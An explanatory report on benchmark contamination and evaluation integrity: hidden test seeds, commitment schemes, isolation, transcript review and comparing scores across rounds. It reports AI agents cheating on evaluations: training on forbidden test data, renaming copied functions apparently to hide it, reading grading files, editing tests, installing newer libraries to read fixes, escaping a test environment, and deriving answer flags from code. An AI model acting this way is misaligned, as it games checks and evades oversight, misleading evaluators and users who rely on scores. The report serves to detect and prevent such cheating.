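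The agent used these pages to improve its answers. On MedMCQA, its provisional answer was correct 19% of the time when it found a leak and 79% one step later. The 19% is low partly because Wang and colleagues counted a missing answer as wrong. By the end, the agent had answered about 95% of the leaked questions correctly, compared with 85% of the rest. If it would have scored 85% on the leaked questions without the leaks, they added about 2.5 points to its total of 87%.

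Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, but this seems too high. The figure comes from 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and matches the drop from 24.8% accuracy overall to 20.8% on questions where no suspicious web address appeared in the search results. The agent could get a suspicious address in its results without seeing an answer, and it opened a page with the answer for only three of the 149 questions. Unless the judge missed others, leaked answers could have added at most two points.

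A high leak rate can also have little effect on a strong model's score. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without.

### Agents that trained on the test

In the cases described so far, the agent used the answer itself. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a small language model, internet access and ten hours on one GPU, and asked them to train the model to do well on a named public benchmark. The rules prohibited training on the benchmark's test data. A language model then checked each agent's code and data for violations.

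The agents often mentioned the rule in their notes, but the checks flagged contamination 23 times across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6 received 12 of those flags in 84 runs. It also had the highest average score, which suggests to Rank and colleagues that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. But the connection is weak, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags.

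The agents obtained the test material in several ways. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science benchmark and repeated them ten times in the training data. Opus 4.6 copied programming problems and, in one case, added "_custom" to the function names, apparently to disguise the copying. Kimi K2.5 read the grading files of a medical benchmark and wrote training examples to match the criteria. Some violations may have been accidental. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on the test data of one benchmark, which is labelled "train" on Hugging Face.

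Rank and colleagues gave every flagged run the score of the untrained model, so the cheating that the checks caught did not raise the published averages. The checking model may have missed some violations and flagged some legitimate runs.

### What hidden inputs would have stopped

A copied answer is correct for one input, while a copied program may be correct for every input. Replacing the public inputs with new hidden ones would therefore have stopped only some of these cases:

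| What the agent obtained | Would new hidden inputs have stopped it? |
|---|---|
| Answers to exam questions | Yes, because no web page would contain answers to the new questions |
| Test questions to use as training data | Yes, but the agent could still write practice questions to fit the grading criteria |
| A flag from an online write-up | Partly, because the old flag would be wrong but the write-up would still explain the method |
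| A flag left in a configuration file | No, because the file would contain the new flag |
| A later fix from the project's history or website | No, because the fix works on any input |
| The original code of a game | No, if the original handles every hidden scenario |

Stored routes don't work in the courier problem because the orders are hidden. But if the agent found a program online that did well in the original contest, that program would also do well on any orders the generator produced. To prevent this, the operator would have to keep the agent offline or change the problem enough that the old program no longer worked.

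### What to keep out of the agent's reach

When the generator is public, the operator has to keep several things away from the agent during the run:

- The seed, which could leak through a configuration file, as CAISI's flag did.
- The expected outputs and the reference solution, along with the hidden inputs if the agent doesn't need to read them. GameLogicBench's grader runs on a copy of the agent's finished work, in a separate container without network access.
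- The working copy of the grader. Its source code can be public, but the agent must not be able to edit the copy that produces the score or read the values it computes. CAISI saw several models edit SWE-bench tests. This had no effect because the harness restores the tests before grading.
- Earlier submissions, because a program that did well on the last set of hidden inputs will probably do well on the next.
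- Logs of earlier runs, which contain those submissions. They may also contain hidden cases if the agent had to read them, as in the power benchmark, where Trashchenkov publishes only totals for the hidden cases.

A fresh container for each run prevents one agent from finding files that another left behind, but the operator has to block access to submissions and logs on the public web separately.

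### Isolation

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says that the agency will run coding evaluations fully offline, but will let agents in cybersecurity evaluations install software packages and visit approved websites. Package installers can also leak answers. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 used one to install a newer version of the library it was supposed to repair, then read the new source code. An operator can avoid this by installing the required packages before the run.

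Blocking internet access makes a test less realistic, since programmers normally have it. Differences in access also affect comparisons between evaluators. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and discovered this only by reading the other evaluators' published logs. Search agents cannot work offline, so Wang and colleagues suggest giving every agent the same closed collection of sources.

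PostTrainBench shows that telling an agent not to look for answers is no substitute for a safeguard. Angulo and colleagues do not count such instructions as safeguards because the agent being tested has to cooperate for them to work.

Technical barriers can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Angulo and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the environment's boundary separately, because an agent's own log is poor evidence that the agent stayed within it.

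### Reviewing the logs

Logs can also reveal gaps in isolation that the operator doesn't know about. CAISI had too many logs for people to read, so it used language models as reviewers. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), each reviewer received the log, the official score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat, with examples. The reviewer then rated its confidence in each suspected case from 1 to 10. CAISI averaged the ratings of several reviewers, kept cases with an average of at least 5, and had people check the successful ones.

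The intended solution helped the reviewers recognise shortcuts and reduced false alarms. An operator with hidden inputs can do an even simpler check by searching the logs for those inputs. If the agent was never supposed to see them, a long exact match is strong evidence of a leak. A match on a single number such as 37 proves little, because an agent might try it by chance.

Log review can miss a fix that a model recalls from training, because there is no record of the model looking it up. It is also less likely to catch copied code that an agent has rewritten. CAISI acknowledges that its tool may have missed cases.

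The operator also has to decide how to score a run in which the agent cheated. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks by itself and copies the answers to another 10. Its score is 70% if the copied answers count, 60% if they count as failures, and 67% if the operator drops those 10 tasks. CAISI suggests discarding such runs when they are rare and automatically marking them as failures when they are common. The choice can change a ranking, so the operator should make it before seeing any scores.

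## What outsiders can reproduce and check

AMD calls its hidden-shape protocol fully reproducible, although nobody outside the company can repeat the published scores. Both can be true, because "reproducible" can mean that an outsider can get the exact score again, repeat the procedure on new inputs, or arrive at the same ranking of agents.

### The exact score, the procedure and the ranking

| Claim | While the seed is secret | After the operator reveals the seed |
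|---|---|---|
| The exact score | Nobody outside can repeat it | Anyone can regrade the saved answers |
| The procedure on new inputs | Anyone can repeat it | Anyone can repeat it |
| The ranking | A new draw usually confirms large differences, but not small ones | Anyone can recompute it from the saved answers |

An outsider can roughly check the official score by testing the same agent on a new draw from the public generator. If the official score has a standard error of 2 percentage points and the new draw is equally large, the two scores could differ by up to 5.5 points by chance alone, using a 95% margin (1.96 × √2 × 2). The outsider could therefore probably detect that an operator had inflated the score by ten points, but not by three. Drawing more cases helps only a little. Even with unlimited cases, the margin would be 3.9 points, because the official score would still have its own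 sampling error.

When two agents perform similarly, their ranking can change from one draw of test configurations to the next. Suppose the measured difference between them has a standard error of 2 points on any one draw. If one agent is truly 3 points better, a single draw puts it ahead 93% of the time, and two independent draws agree on the order 88% of the time. If it is only 1 point better, two draws agree 57% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

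*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) estimates how uncertain the ranks are on BIRD, a test of turning questions into database queries. After allowing for chance and errors in the answer key, it finds that the top entry, which scored 74.9%, could rank anywhere from 1st to 13th. The true range is probably narrower, because the estimate does not account for all the entries answering the same questions, which makes the differences between their scores more reliable.

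An outsider who has the exact inputs may still get a different score, because the agent may behave differently. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran agents five times on public benchmarks and found that many published scores were higher than the best of the five runs. Some of the discrepancies came from the evaluations. The developers of two agents had counted some failed tasks as successes. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of real websites, limits how often an agent can post on its copy of Reddit, so results depend on the order of the tasks.

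Revealing a seed lets outsiders regrade an agent's output, but they may not be able to reproduce that output. Regrading is enough for the courier problem, where the output is a program that anyone can run on the same orders, though a slower computer may exceed the two-second limit. If an agent must read each case, the operator also has to publish the agent's answers, because the model's developer may have changed or withdrawn the model.

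### Committing to a seed

If an operator reveals a seed after the round, outsiders need to know that the operator really used it. Otherwise the operator could look at the scores, then find and reveal a seed that gives a more convenient result. A commitment scheme prevents this by using a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a 256-bit string. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one.

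1. Before the round, the operator picks a long random seed s and a second random value r, and identifies the exact version v of the generator.
2. The operator computes c = SHA-256(s ‖ r ‖ v), where ‖ means joining the values end to end, and publishes c.
3. The operator generates the tests from s and scores the agents.
4. After the round, the operator publishes s, r and v, along with the agents' answers.
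5. Anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with c, then run version v of the generator with s and regrade the answers.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the two properties a commitment c needs. It must be hiding, meaning that c leaks nothing about the committed values, and binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly open the same c to different values. The random value r helps with hiding because it stops an entrant from finding a short seed by checking every possible seed against c.

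The commitment includes the version v because an operator who committed only to the seed could change the generator afterwards. The safest choice for v is a hash of the whole generator, including its libraries, since an update to a random-number function can change what a seed produces. The three values also need fixed lengths, so that the joined string can be split in only one way. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes a commit-and-reveal protocol on a blockchain for benchmark scores. A blockchain would give each commitment a public date, though a dated post on several independent websites might work as well.

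*MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) already uses most of this approach. It tests language models on medical physics problems, such as how long to run a treatment beam to deliver a prescribed dose. The ten generators are public and anyone can practise on seeds 0 to 9, but the seeds for the 1,200 test items come from a secret 32-byte key. Nusrat published a hash that covers the identifiers and parameters of every test item, and further hashes that fix the wording and the grader.

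Nusrat keeps the key and scores models on request, so outsiders cannot check the items against the commitment unless Nusrat discloses them. Even so, it already deters tampering, because if Nusrat replaced an awkward item, the items would no longer match the commitment.

The answers also have to depend on the secret, or people may be able to work them out from the published code. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation took a few hours to work out how a hacking benchmark produced its flags, the strings that count as answers. They could then compute the flag for any task. According to Angulo and colleagues, OpenAI states in its own account that the method can be recovered from the benchmark's published code. If each flag had depended on a secret key, reading the code would not have been enough to compute it.

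### Shared seeds and chosen seeds

A hash commitment proves that the operator fixed the seed before the round, but not that the operator kept it secret. The hash would be the same even if the operator had given the seed to a friendly developer weeks earlier.

It also doesn't prove that the operator picked the seed blindly. Suppose two agents are equally good, and the difference between their scores varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of 2 points. An operator who tries ten seeds and commits to the one that most favours the first agent gives it a lead of about 3 points. With 1,000 seeds, the lead is about 6.5 points. This is feasible for courier programs, since 1,000 draws of 100 cases take about 56 hours per program on one processor core. It would take far longer with agents that work for hours on each case. The operator would also need to have the agents, or similar ones, before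 committing to a seed.

The remedy for chosen seeds is to add randomness that nobody could have known at the time of the commitment. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) uses drand, a network of computers that jointly publishes a new random value every three seconds, which no single member can predict or control. The protocol addresses a slightly different problem, in which the owner of a private test set wants to prove its quality by disclosing a sample. The owner commits to every item, and a drand value published afterwards determines which items the owner must disclose.

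To choose a seed, the operator commits to a secret value s and names a future beacon value b. When b appears, the operator computes the seed t = SHA-256(s ‖ b) and generates the tests from it. The operator cannot control t because b was unknown when s was fixed, and entrants cannot compute t while s is secret. After the round, the operator reveals s so that anyone can repeat the calculation.

An operator could still cheat by preparing several commitments and publishing only the one with the most favorable draw. Karamuk and colleagues calculate how much this helps in their setting. If ten of 1,000 items are faulty and a random tenth are disclosed, the owner has a 35% chance that no faulty item appears. With five secret attempts, the chance of getting at least one such draw rises to 88%. To prevent this, their protocol gives each audit a name agreed in advance, and independent servers accept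 only one commitment under that name. An operator might also abandon a round after an unfavorable draw and blame a technical failure, so auditors ask the servers directly what the owner registered. A benchmark operator could do the same by announcing one numbered commitment per round and explaining any round it cancels.

Beacons can also reduce the harm from a shared seed if entrants submit their agents before b appears. Knowing s in advance would not help a developer, since the tests also depend on b. Outsiders can check that a program or an open-weight model has not changed since the deadline by comparing the file with a hash taken then, but if a model runs on a company's own servers, they have to trust the company that it has not changed.

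*LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes a similar exam, to be held occasionally. The organisers would publish the rules in advance, freeze all submissions before revealing any tasks, run every submission in the same harness, and release the tasks and the harness afterwards. Entrants could submit either the model itself or a fixed version of a company's service.

### An independent evaluator with a funder

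For many private tests, outsiders trust an independent organisation to keep the tests, run the models and report the scores, with no cryptography involved. Epoch AI does this with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. People write the problems themselves, so outsiders have no generator from which to draw new ones.

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a record FrontierMath score for its o3 model. A LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, then drew attention to the funding, which few people had known about. By 21 January 2025 it was a public scandal, as Meyer (2025) reported for Fortune in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that it had the questions and solutions except for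 a holdout of 50.

The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed agreements to keep them confidential. Most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. In a reply to the LessWrong post, Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu said that a contract had limited what the group could disclose, and that the group should have insisted on telling the contributors. He also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems.

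Besiroglu cited the holdout as an extra safeguard before it existed. *bruce's shortform*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a clarification from Epoch AI's side saying so. Even a finished holdout of 50 problems would be a weak check. If a model solves about a quarter of the problems, the gap between its scores on the holdout and on the other 250 problems has a margin of error of about ±13 percentage points, so OpenAI could have gained ten points from its access without the holdout clearly showing it.

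A company that has the questions and promises not to train on them can still use them to choose between training methods or to decide how long its model should think, which gives it an advantage over competitors that don't have them. Whether OpenAI did any of this matters less for the benchmark's credibility than the fact that outsiders had no way to find out.

Epoch AI's pages now state beside the scores that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and still has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists 350 problems, 12 of them public. The updated set has 338 problems, 12 of them also public, and Epoch AI reports scores on the rest unless it says otherwise.

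A public generator removes much of this conflict of interest, because every company can make the same practice material. A funder could gain an unfair advantage only by learning the seed, which changes each round, or by influencing which task families the operator includes. Outsiders can at least examine the choice of families.

### Sealed hardware

When an outside evaluator tests a company's model, usually either the company receives the questions or the evaluator receives the model. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a way to avoid both, using processors that keep the contents of their memory encrypted while they compute. The test runs on a machine with these processors, and only the agreed results leave it.

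Google DeepMind used this system to have Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite tested on two private sets of prompts. One was AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and this testing was done with the evaluation organisation AVERI. The other came from Singapore's AI safety institute and covered harmful content specific to Singapore.

Sealed hardware keeps the hidden test cases from the company that hosts the model, which receives them in the power benchmark and in MedPhysBench. But outsiders have to trust the hardware. *IMMACULATE* (2026) compares it with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that it ran a calculation correctly without showing the data. The proofs give stronger guarantees but require much more computation, while sealed hardware runs at nearly full speed. Neither method shows the public whether the questions are good.

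A benchmark with a generator could go further and let the sealed machine pick the seed, so that nobody would have it to share. Agents would be harder to test this way than chatbots, because the tools, files and websites they use would also have to be inside the machine or be reached through a guarded connection.

### Access on request

Some researchers show the hidden material to people who request it for a good reason. *EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) studies whether coding agents can tell which of their earlier checks still hold after other code has changed. It uses small generated software projects, each with 96 behaviours to classify and 576 hidden tests. The names in each project are invented, so a model cannot recall them from training.

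Hsu and colleagues published the generator's design, the rules for changing the code, the test procedure and the analysis code. Outsiders can use these to judge the method or to build new projects. The researchers share the study's own projects, tests and answers only with people who justify their request. Each copy they share contains a canary string unique to the person who asked, so if the string turns up on a website or in a model's output, they will know whose copy leaked.

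Sharing the private test configurations with a few outsiders gives them the exact inputs behind the scores, which the public generator cannot provide. The traceable string in the files discourages carelessness, but a recipient who wanted to leak them could find and delete it. The benchmark's developers also choose who may check their work. A journal or an independent archive could make that decision instead.

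### Data that a model can answer but not learn from

Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, object to keeping tests private, which makes independent checks harder, and to constantly changing them, which makes it hard to follow progress over the years. They propose publishing test questions in a form that lets a model answer them but makes them useless for training.

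A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it stores two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, for every token, or piece of text. The model uses these stored numbers, the KV cache, to write its answer without processing the question again. Ordinary training uses the tokens themselves. For each question, Al-Lawati and colleagues would therefore release the correct answer in plain text, the KV cache, and one further list of numbers from the second-to-last layer, but not the question itself.

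The proposal has three conditions for releasing a question as numbers instead of text. Nobody should be able to recover the question with reasonable resources. A model should give roughly the same answer from the numbers as from the text. And because each model has its own internal numbers, it should be possible to translate the release from one widely used "anchor" model to others. This translation relies on evidence that different models' internal representations are becoming more alike.

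The first condition looks very hard to meet with this format. In a standard model, a token's value at the first layer depends only on the token and sometimes on its position. Anyone with a copy of the anchor model could compute that value for every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 100,000, and find the match. Repeating this for each position would recover the whole question. Leaving the first layer out of the release would block this particular shortcut, but the model could not generate more than one token without it.

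The release may also be usable for training. If a model can use the numbers to calculate how likely the correct answer is, a developer can train the model to make that answer more likely. The developer would have to do this deliberately, so the format might still prevent accidental contamination from web crawls. Both objections follow from how the models work, and an experiment could settle them quickly.

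The idea also works better for questions than for agent tasks, because an agent's actions determine which files and error messages it reads, and nobody could have converted those in advance.

### Errors in hidden tests

The most serious argument against secret tests is that secrecy hides mistakes in them. Outsiders could document the faulty tasks in SWE-bench only because the tasks were public, and the power benchmark's grader error was discovered only because the benchmark's operator could compare individual answers. Zhu and colleagues examined ten well-known open agent benchmarks and found grading flaws in seven. KernelBench's narrow tests, for example, overstated the share of correct kernels by about 31 percentage points.

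Operators can reply that outsiders can find such errors without the hidden cases, by inspecting sample cases and retired rounds. A public generator makes this reply much stronger, because outsiders can generate their own samples instead of relying on the operator's selection. If a fault affects one case in 200, 1,000 new cases will almost certainly include at least one faulty case.

Nusrat checked MedPhysBench by having a second program written to solve the same problems. On 60,000 items the two programs agreed to about 15 decimal places, but both followed the same written specification, which was wrong. After the test runs, Nusrat read the official report on radiation shielding and found that some items misstated one of its rules and left another point open. In two published examples, the misstated rule makes a protective wall 1.3% too thin. The grader accepts errors of only 1%, so it can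 reject answers that follow the report. Of the nine answers it had marked wrong for the four best models, four had followed the report.

Anyone who knew the subject and examined the public generators and that report could have found the misstated rule without seeing any hidden items.

Other errors affect only the hidden files. Hsu and colleagues found that their test folders contained leftover compiled code from an older version of each project. Two agents relied on it and scored 0.694 and 0.718, while two others found it, distrusted it and scored 1.000 and 0.970. The researchers also discarded one project because files from an earlier process had got into it. Outsiders could not have found either problem from the published design. To find errors of this kind, they need the actual files, on request or after the round.

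Outsiders can fully inspect a round once it is retired, but by the time they find a fault, a company may have advertised its score and customers may have chosen a product. The operator can still correct the record if it has kept the agents' answers, since regrading them takes little work. Disclosing a random tenth of the hidden cases immediately would let outsiders find some faults sooner. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that if 50 of 1,000 cases were faulty, this sample would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time, but if just one were faulty, the sample would include it 10% of the time.

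### How often benchmarks hold anything back

In July 2024, Kapoor and colleagues surveyed 17 agent benchmarks and asked whether each kept back the right kind of material. They argued that the broader the claim, the more the hidden tasks should differ from the public ones:

| What the benchmark claims to measure | What it should hold back | Benchmarks that did, or planned to |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed kind of problem | New cases of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
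| One task under changing conditions | Cases from changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one field | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Tasks in any field | Whole fields | 0 of 2 |

Seven of the 17 benchmarks had no held-out set and no stated plan for one. This affected results on WebArena, where the leading agent, STeP, scored 35.8%. Its developers had written fixed routines for the benchmark's tasks, such as adding a particular ending to a web address to reach a user's profile. This was reasonable for their purposes, but it made the score a poor guide to how the agent would do on other websites.

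By this standard, new seeds from a public generator satisfy only the first row, and any broader claim requires withheld task families as well.

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, published by Zhu and colleagues in 2025, addresses similar concerns. Only three of the ten benchmarks they assessed took measures against contamination. Two had private test sets, and the third, MLE-bench, measured contamination and copying. MLE-bench was also the only one with a plan to update its tasks and the only one to report statistical significance. A private test set did not guarantee quality. SWE-Lancer had one, but an agent could overwrite its test files and score 100% without solving any tasks.

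The 2026 audit by Angulo and colleagues examined what evaluators disclose. They registered their method in advance and had two outside coders read 41 documents, 38 of which were included in the final count. For the first capability score in each document, the coders noted whether the text fully stated, partly stated or omitted each of eight facts. One was the test's regeneration status: whether people can generate the test afresh or have only a fixed set of items.

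| Type of document | Number | Regeneration status fully stated | Mentioned at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' reports on their own models | 12 | 0% | 0% |
| Benchmark papers | 19 | 21% | 95% |
| Third-party evaluations | 7 | 0% | 14% |

The 21% is four papers, and even these may not have published a generator, because a paper that plainly said it had none also got full marks. Only two of the 38 documents fully described a safeguard against direct contamination, and none addressed all five types of contamination.

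These figures are also approximate, because the coders disagreed about more than run-time safeguards. Angulo and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Across the eight facts, kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21. When one coder coded five documents a second time, kappa between the two attempts was 0.84, so carelessness does not seem to be the main cause of the disagreement.

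Some of the low kappa values are misleading. The coders gave the same code for derivative contamination in 79% of the documents, but kappa was 0.00 because nearly every code was "absent" and chance alone would have produced that much agreement. Other disagreements were real, such as in the 10 of 35 documents where the coders picked different scores to examine.

Regeneration status had the highest kappa, 0.35, yet the coders disagreed on 41% of the documents. One of the study's authors settled the disputed cases after the agreement figures were final. Other coders could therefore produce different percentages, but companies' own reports would probably still have the lowest, since none of the 12 mentioned regeneration.

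Angulo and colleagues suggest that an operator who cannot publish a generator should say that the test will lose value over time, and name a date after which its scores are no longer comparable.

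## Extending a benchmark over successive rounds

Once an operator reveals a seed, anyone can rebuild the hidden cases and train on them, so later models must be tested on cases generated from a new seed. A leak has the same effect, but the operator may not notice it for months. Changing the seed on a fixed schedule limits how long an unnoticed leak can distort the scores. However, a score on the new cases may not mean the same as an equal score on the old ones.

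### The cycle of a round

In each round, all systems face the same hidden draw. The operator goes through five steps:

1. Draw a new secret seed, publish a commitment to it and generate the cases.
2. Validate every case by checking that the grader accepts the reference solution and rejects unfinished work. Software tests need several repetitions, because some pass or fail at random.
3. Score the new systems and a few old reference systems in the same harness, once each, since repeated scoring leaks information.
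4. Retire the round on a date announced in advance, or immediately if a case leaks.
5. Publish the seed, the cases, the systems' answers and the logs.

Every published score should come with the exact version of the generator, the grader, the harness and the reference systems, since changing any of them can move the scores. In February 2026, the operators of SWE-rebench, a leaderboard that tests coding agents on recent GitHub fixes, changed their harness. They removed worked examples from the prompt, dropped an 80-step limit and, for some tasks, began telling agents the names of functions that the tests call. The last change fixes a fault that OpenAI had found in SWE-bench Verified. But scores from before and after these changes come from different tests, even if the tasks are equally hard.

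### Comparing scores from two rounds

A system that scores 0.88 in round two has not necessarily beaten one that scored 0.85 in round one, because the second draw may be easier. The operator can estimate the difference by running an unchanged reference system in both rounds. Suppose it scores r₁ = 0.80 in round one and r₂ = 0.86 in round two. If the new round raises every system's score by the same amount, a score of s₂ in round two corresponds on the first scale to

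$$s_1 = s_2 - (r_2 - r_1)$$

For the new system, this gives 0.88 − 0.06 = 0.82, which is below 0.85.

The corrected score combines three measurements, so it is less certain than the raw one. With 100 pass-or-fail cases per round and independent errors, its 95% margin is about ±0.12. The correction may also be unnecessary. If the generator is unchanged, the two rounds are equally hard on average, and with 100 cases a reference system's score can easily change by six points by chance. Correcting for that change helps if the new system and the reference tend to fail the same cases, but it only adds noise if their failures are unrelated.

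A constant shift also works poorly for very low or very high scores. It would turn 0.05 into −0.01, which is impossible, and 0.99 into 0.93. Adjusting the odds, the ratio of successes to failures, avoids this. The reference's odds rose from 4 to about 6.1, a factor of 1.54. Dividing the other systems' odds by 1.54 turns 0.88 into 0.83, 0.05 into 0.03 and 0.99 into 0.985. The two methods nearly agree for systems close to the reference but differ by more than five points at 0.99, so the reference should be about as strong as the systems it is used to compare.

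Neither method works if the new round helps some systems and hurts others. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, ran the same models on tasks from January 2025 and on tasks from March and April:

| Model | January | March–April | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 31.1% | 26.7% | −4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March version) | 21.7% | 21.3% | −0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December version) | 19.1% | 21.9% | +2.8 |
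| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.5% | 12.2% | +3.7 |

With GPT-4.1 as the reference, the December version of DeepSeek-V3 would get a corrected score of 26.3% on the January scale, seven points above its real January score. With Llama 4 Maverick as the reference, it would get 18.2%, less than one point below. Chance may explain much of this difference, since the published percentages correspond to only 117 tasks in January and 105 in the later period. But an operator with only one reference system cannot tell whether it is a good one.

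The correction is even less reliable when the tasks and the harness change together. Between SWE-rebench's January and February 2026 rounds, Kimi K2 Thinking rose from 43.8% to 57.4%, while Kimi K2.5 rose from 37.9% to 58.5%. Using K2 Thinking as the reference would put K2.5 at 44.9% on the January scale, seven points above its actual January score. K2.5 may have gained more from the removal of the step limit, or the February tasks may have suited it better. An operator can separate these explanations by running the reference systems on the new tasks twice, once with the old harness and once with the new one.

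### Rerunning old systems

Running the old systems on the new draw is safer, because all the scores then come from the same cases and nobody has to assume anything about the shift. This is often affordable. For example, SWE-rebench's February round had 57 tasks, and Badertdinov and colleagues run each model five times. If the listed prices are per attempt, five runs with Claude Opus 4.6 at $1.12 per task would cost about $320, and running all 34 systems with February scores would cost about $6,700.

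However, companies withdraw or change older commercial models, and operators stop paying to test models that few people still use. SWE-rebench's operators dropped 13 models in January 2026 and another ten in March. None of the models that Badertdinov and colleagues compared across the two periods in 2025 has a score in the February 2026 round, so GPT-4.1's 26.7% and Claude Opus 4.6's 65.3% cannot be compared through a shared reference system.

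The correction also fails if the reference model is withdrawn. An operator can still compare distant rounds through the rounds between them, provided each round shares at least one system with the next, but the errors accumulate. If each link has an independent standard error of 2 points, a comparison across nine links has a standard error of 6 points.

An open-weight model is a more durable reference because the operator can keep a copy of its weights. Its training also ended before the later rounds, so it cannot have learned their cases. But it becomes a weak reference as newer models improve, because results from a model that solves a tenth of the tasks are little help in estimating how hard the rest are for a model that solves two thirds.

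When a benchmark scores programs, as in the courier problem, the operator can also keep every submitted program and run it on each new set of orders, even after the company has withdrawn the model that wrote it. This works as long as the problem statement stays the same and only the inputs change.

### Three ways to renew a test

To extend a benchmark, an operator can draw new seeds, collect newly published material or have people make new private tasks. The linear-programming benchmark *A²utoLPBench* uses new seeds. The coding benchmarks SWE-rebench, *LiveCodeBench* (2024) and SWE-bench-Live use new material. *LiveCodeBench* collects programming-contest problems, and Zhang, He and colleagues built SWE-bench-Live from GitHub issues (*SWE-bench Goes Live!*, 2025). *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a report by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, describes a set of handmade video games.

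| | New seeds | Newly published material | New handmade tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | *A²utoLPBench* | *LiveCodeBench*, SWE-bench-Live, SWE-rebench | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| Cost of new tasks | About $0.002 to $0.02 for a typical problem | Mostly computing time | Designers' pay, plus at least $270 per game for human testing |
| How often | At any time | Monthly at best | About a year between the last two versions |
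| Contamination route left open | Training on the generator's output | Solutions already on the public web | Leaks through model companies' servers, and training on similar games |

### New seeds and a new writer

In *A²utoLPBench*, the generator picks the numbers, such as the profit on each product and the limits on production, and a language model turns them into a story. Making the 256 published problems took about 12 minutes. At DeepSeek's prices, the model calls would cost about $3 even if every problem were as expensive as the largest ones.

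To see whether scores stay stable, the benchmark's developers ran DeepSeek-V4 on three batches from different seeds, with 32 problems of each size per batch. On most sizes, the scores differed by at most 3 points, or one problem in 32. They differed by 12 to 16 points around the sizes where the model began to fail. Small batches are therefore least reliable at the sizes that best separate models, so an operator should draw more cases at those sizes.

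Even with new seeds, a model could exploit patterns shared by all the generator's tests. The generator always sets the limits so that the best plan uses up all of them exactly. A model that had learned this could solve a set of equations instead of searching for the best plan. This shortcut is inferred from how the generator builds tests, and it may not help much if an agent can already call a standard solver.

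A more surprising problem appeared when the developers changed the model that wrote the stories. On the largest problems, with 40 products and 40 limits, the scores were:

| Model being tested | Stories by MiMo-V2.5 | Stories by DeepSeek-V4 |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 91.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 87.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.3% | 0% |

The method for choosing the numbers and the size of the problems were the same. Layout is one possible cause. Some stories list all the limits together at the end, while others put each limit beside its row of numbers, which is harder for a model to read correctly in a long problem. The second column comes from a single batch, but luck cannot plausibly explain a fall from 91.7% to 0%.

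This is generator drift, in which the published code stays the same but a model inside it changes, which changes the test. Using a reference system to correct the scores would have failed badly here. With DeepSeek-V4 as the reference, MiMo-V2.5's score of 0% would become 8.3% on the old scale, but its real score there was 91.7%. Routine validation can also miss the change, because the generator checks that every number appears in the story, and a badly arranged story can pass that check.

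AMD's hidden kernel shapes face the same risk of drift because a commercial model generates them. An operator can avoid drift by using an open-weight model and saving its weights. The operator can also generate the cases for many rounds at once and release one batch at a time. The same model then generates every round's cases, but a single theft could expose years of tests.

### Newly published code

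*LiveCodeBench* labels each problem with its release date, so an evaluator can score a model only on problems released after its training data ended. Some models did worse on LeetCode problems released after their training cutoff, which suggests that they had trained on the older ones. To compare several models fairly, the evaluator has to use only problems released after the latest cutoff among them, which can leave few problems.

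The labels help only if new problems keep arriving and people use them. *USA*, a September 2026 paper on training language agents, still used a version whose 1,055 problems end in April 2025. Any model with training data from after that month could have seen all of them. SWE-bench-Live's developers also planned monthly updates, and the benchmark's website lists one in June 2025 that raised the total from 1,319 tasks to 1,565.

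Automation makes frequent updates possible. Setting up old software so that its tests run used to take people hundreds of hours. Zhang and colleagues gave this job to an agent. They also restricted the package installer to versions that existed when the code was written, which prevents the clashes between old and new packages that Kio had to repair by hand. Badertdinov and colleagues started with about 450,000 code changes and ended with 21,336 tasks.

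Automatic checks are less thorough than human ones. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a task's tests are fair, but its predictions matched human reviewers' judgments only 67% of the time. Each new round may therefore contain the same kinds of faulty tests that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

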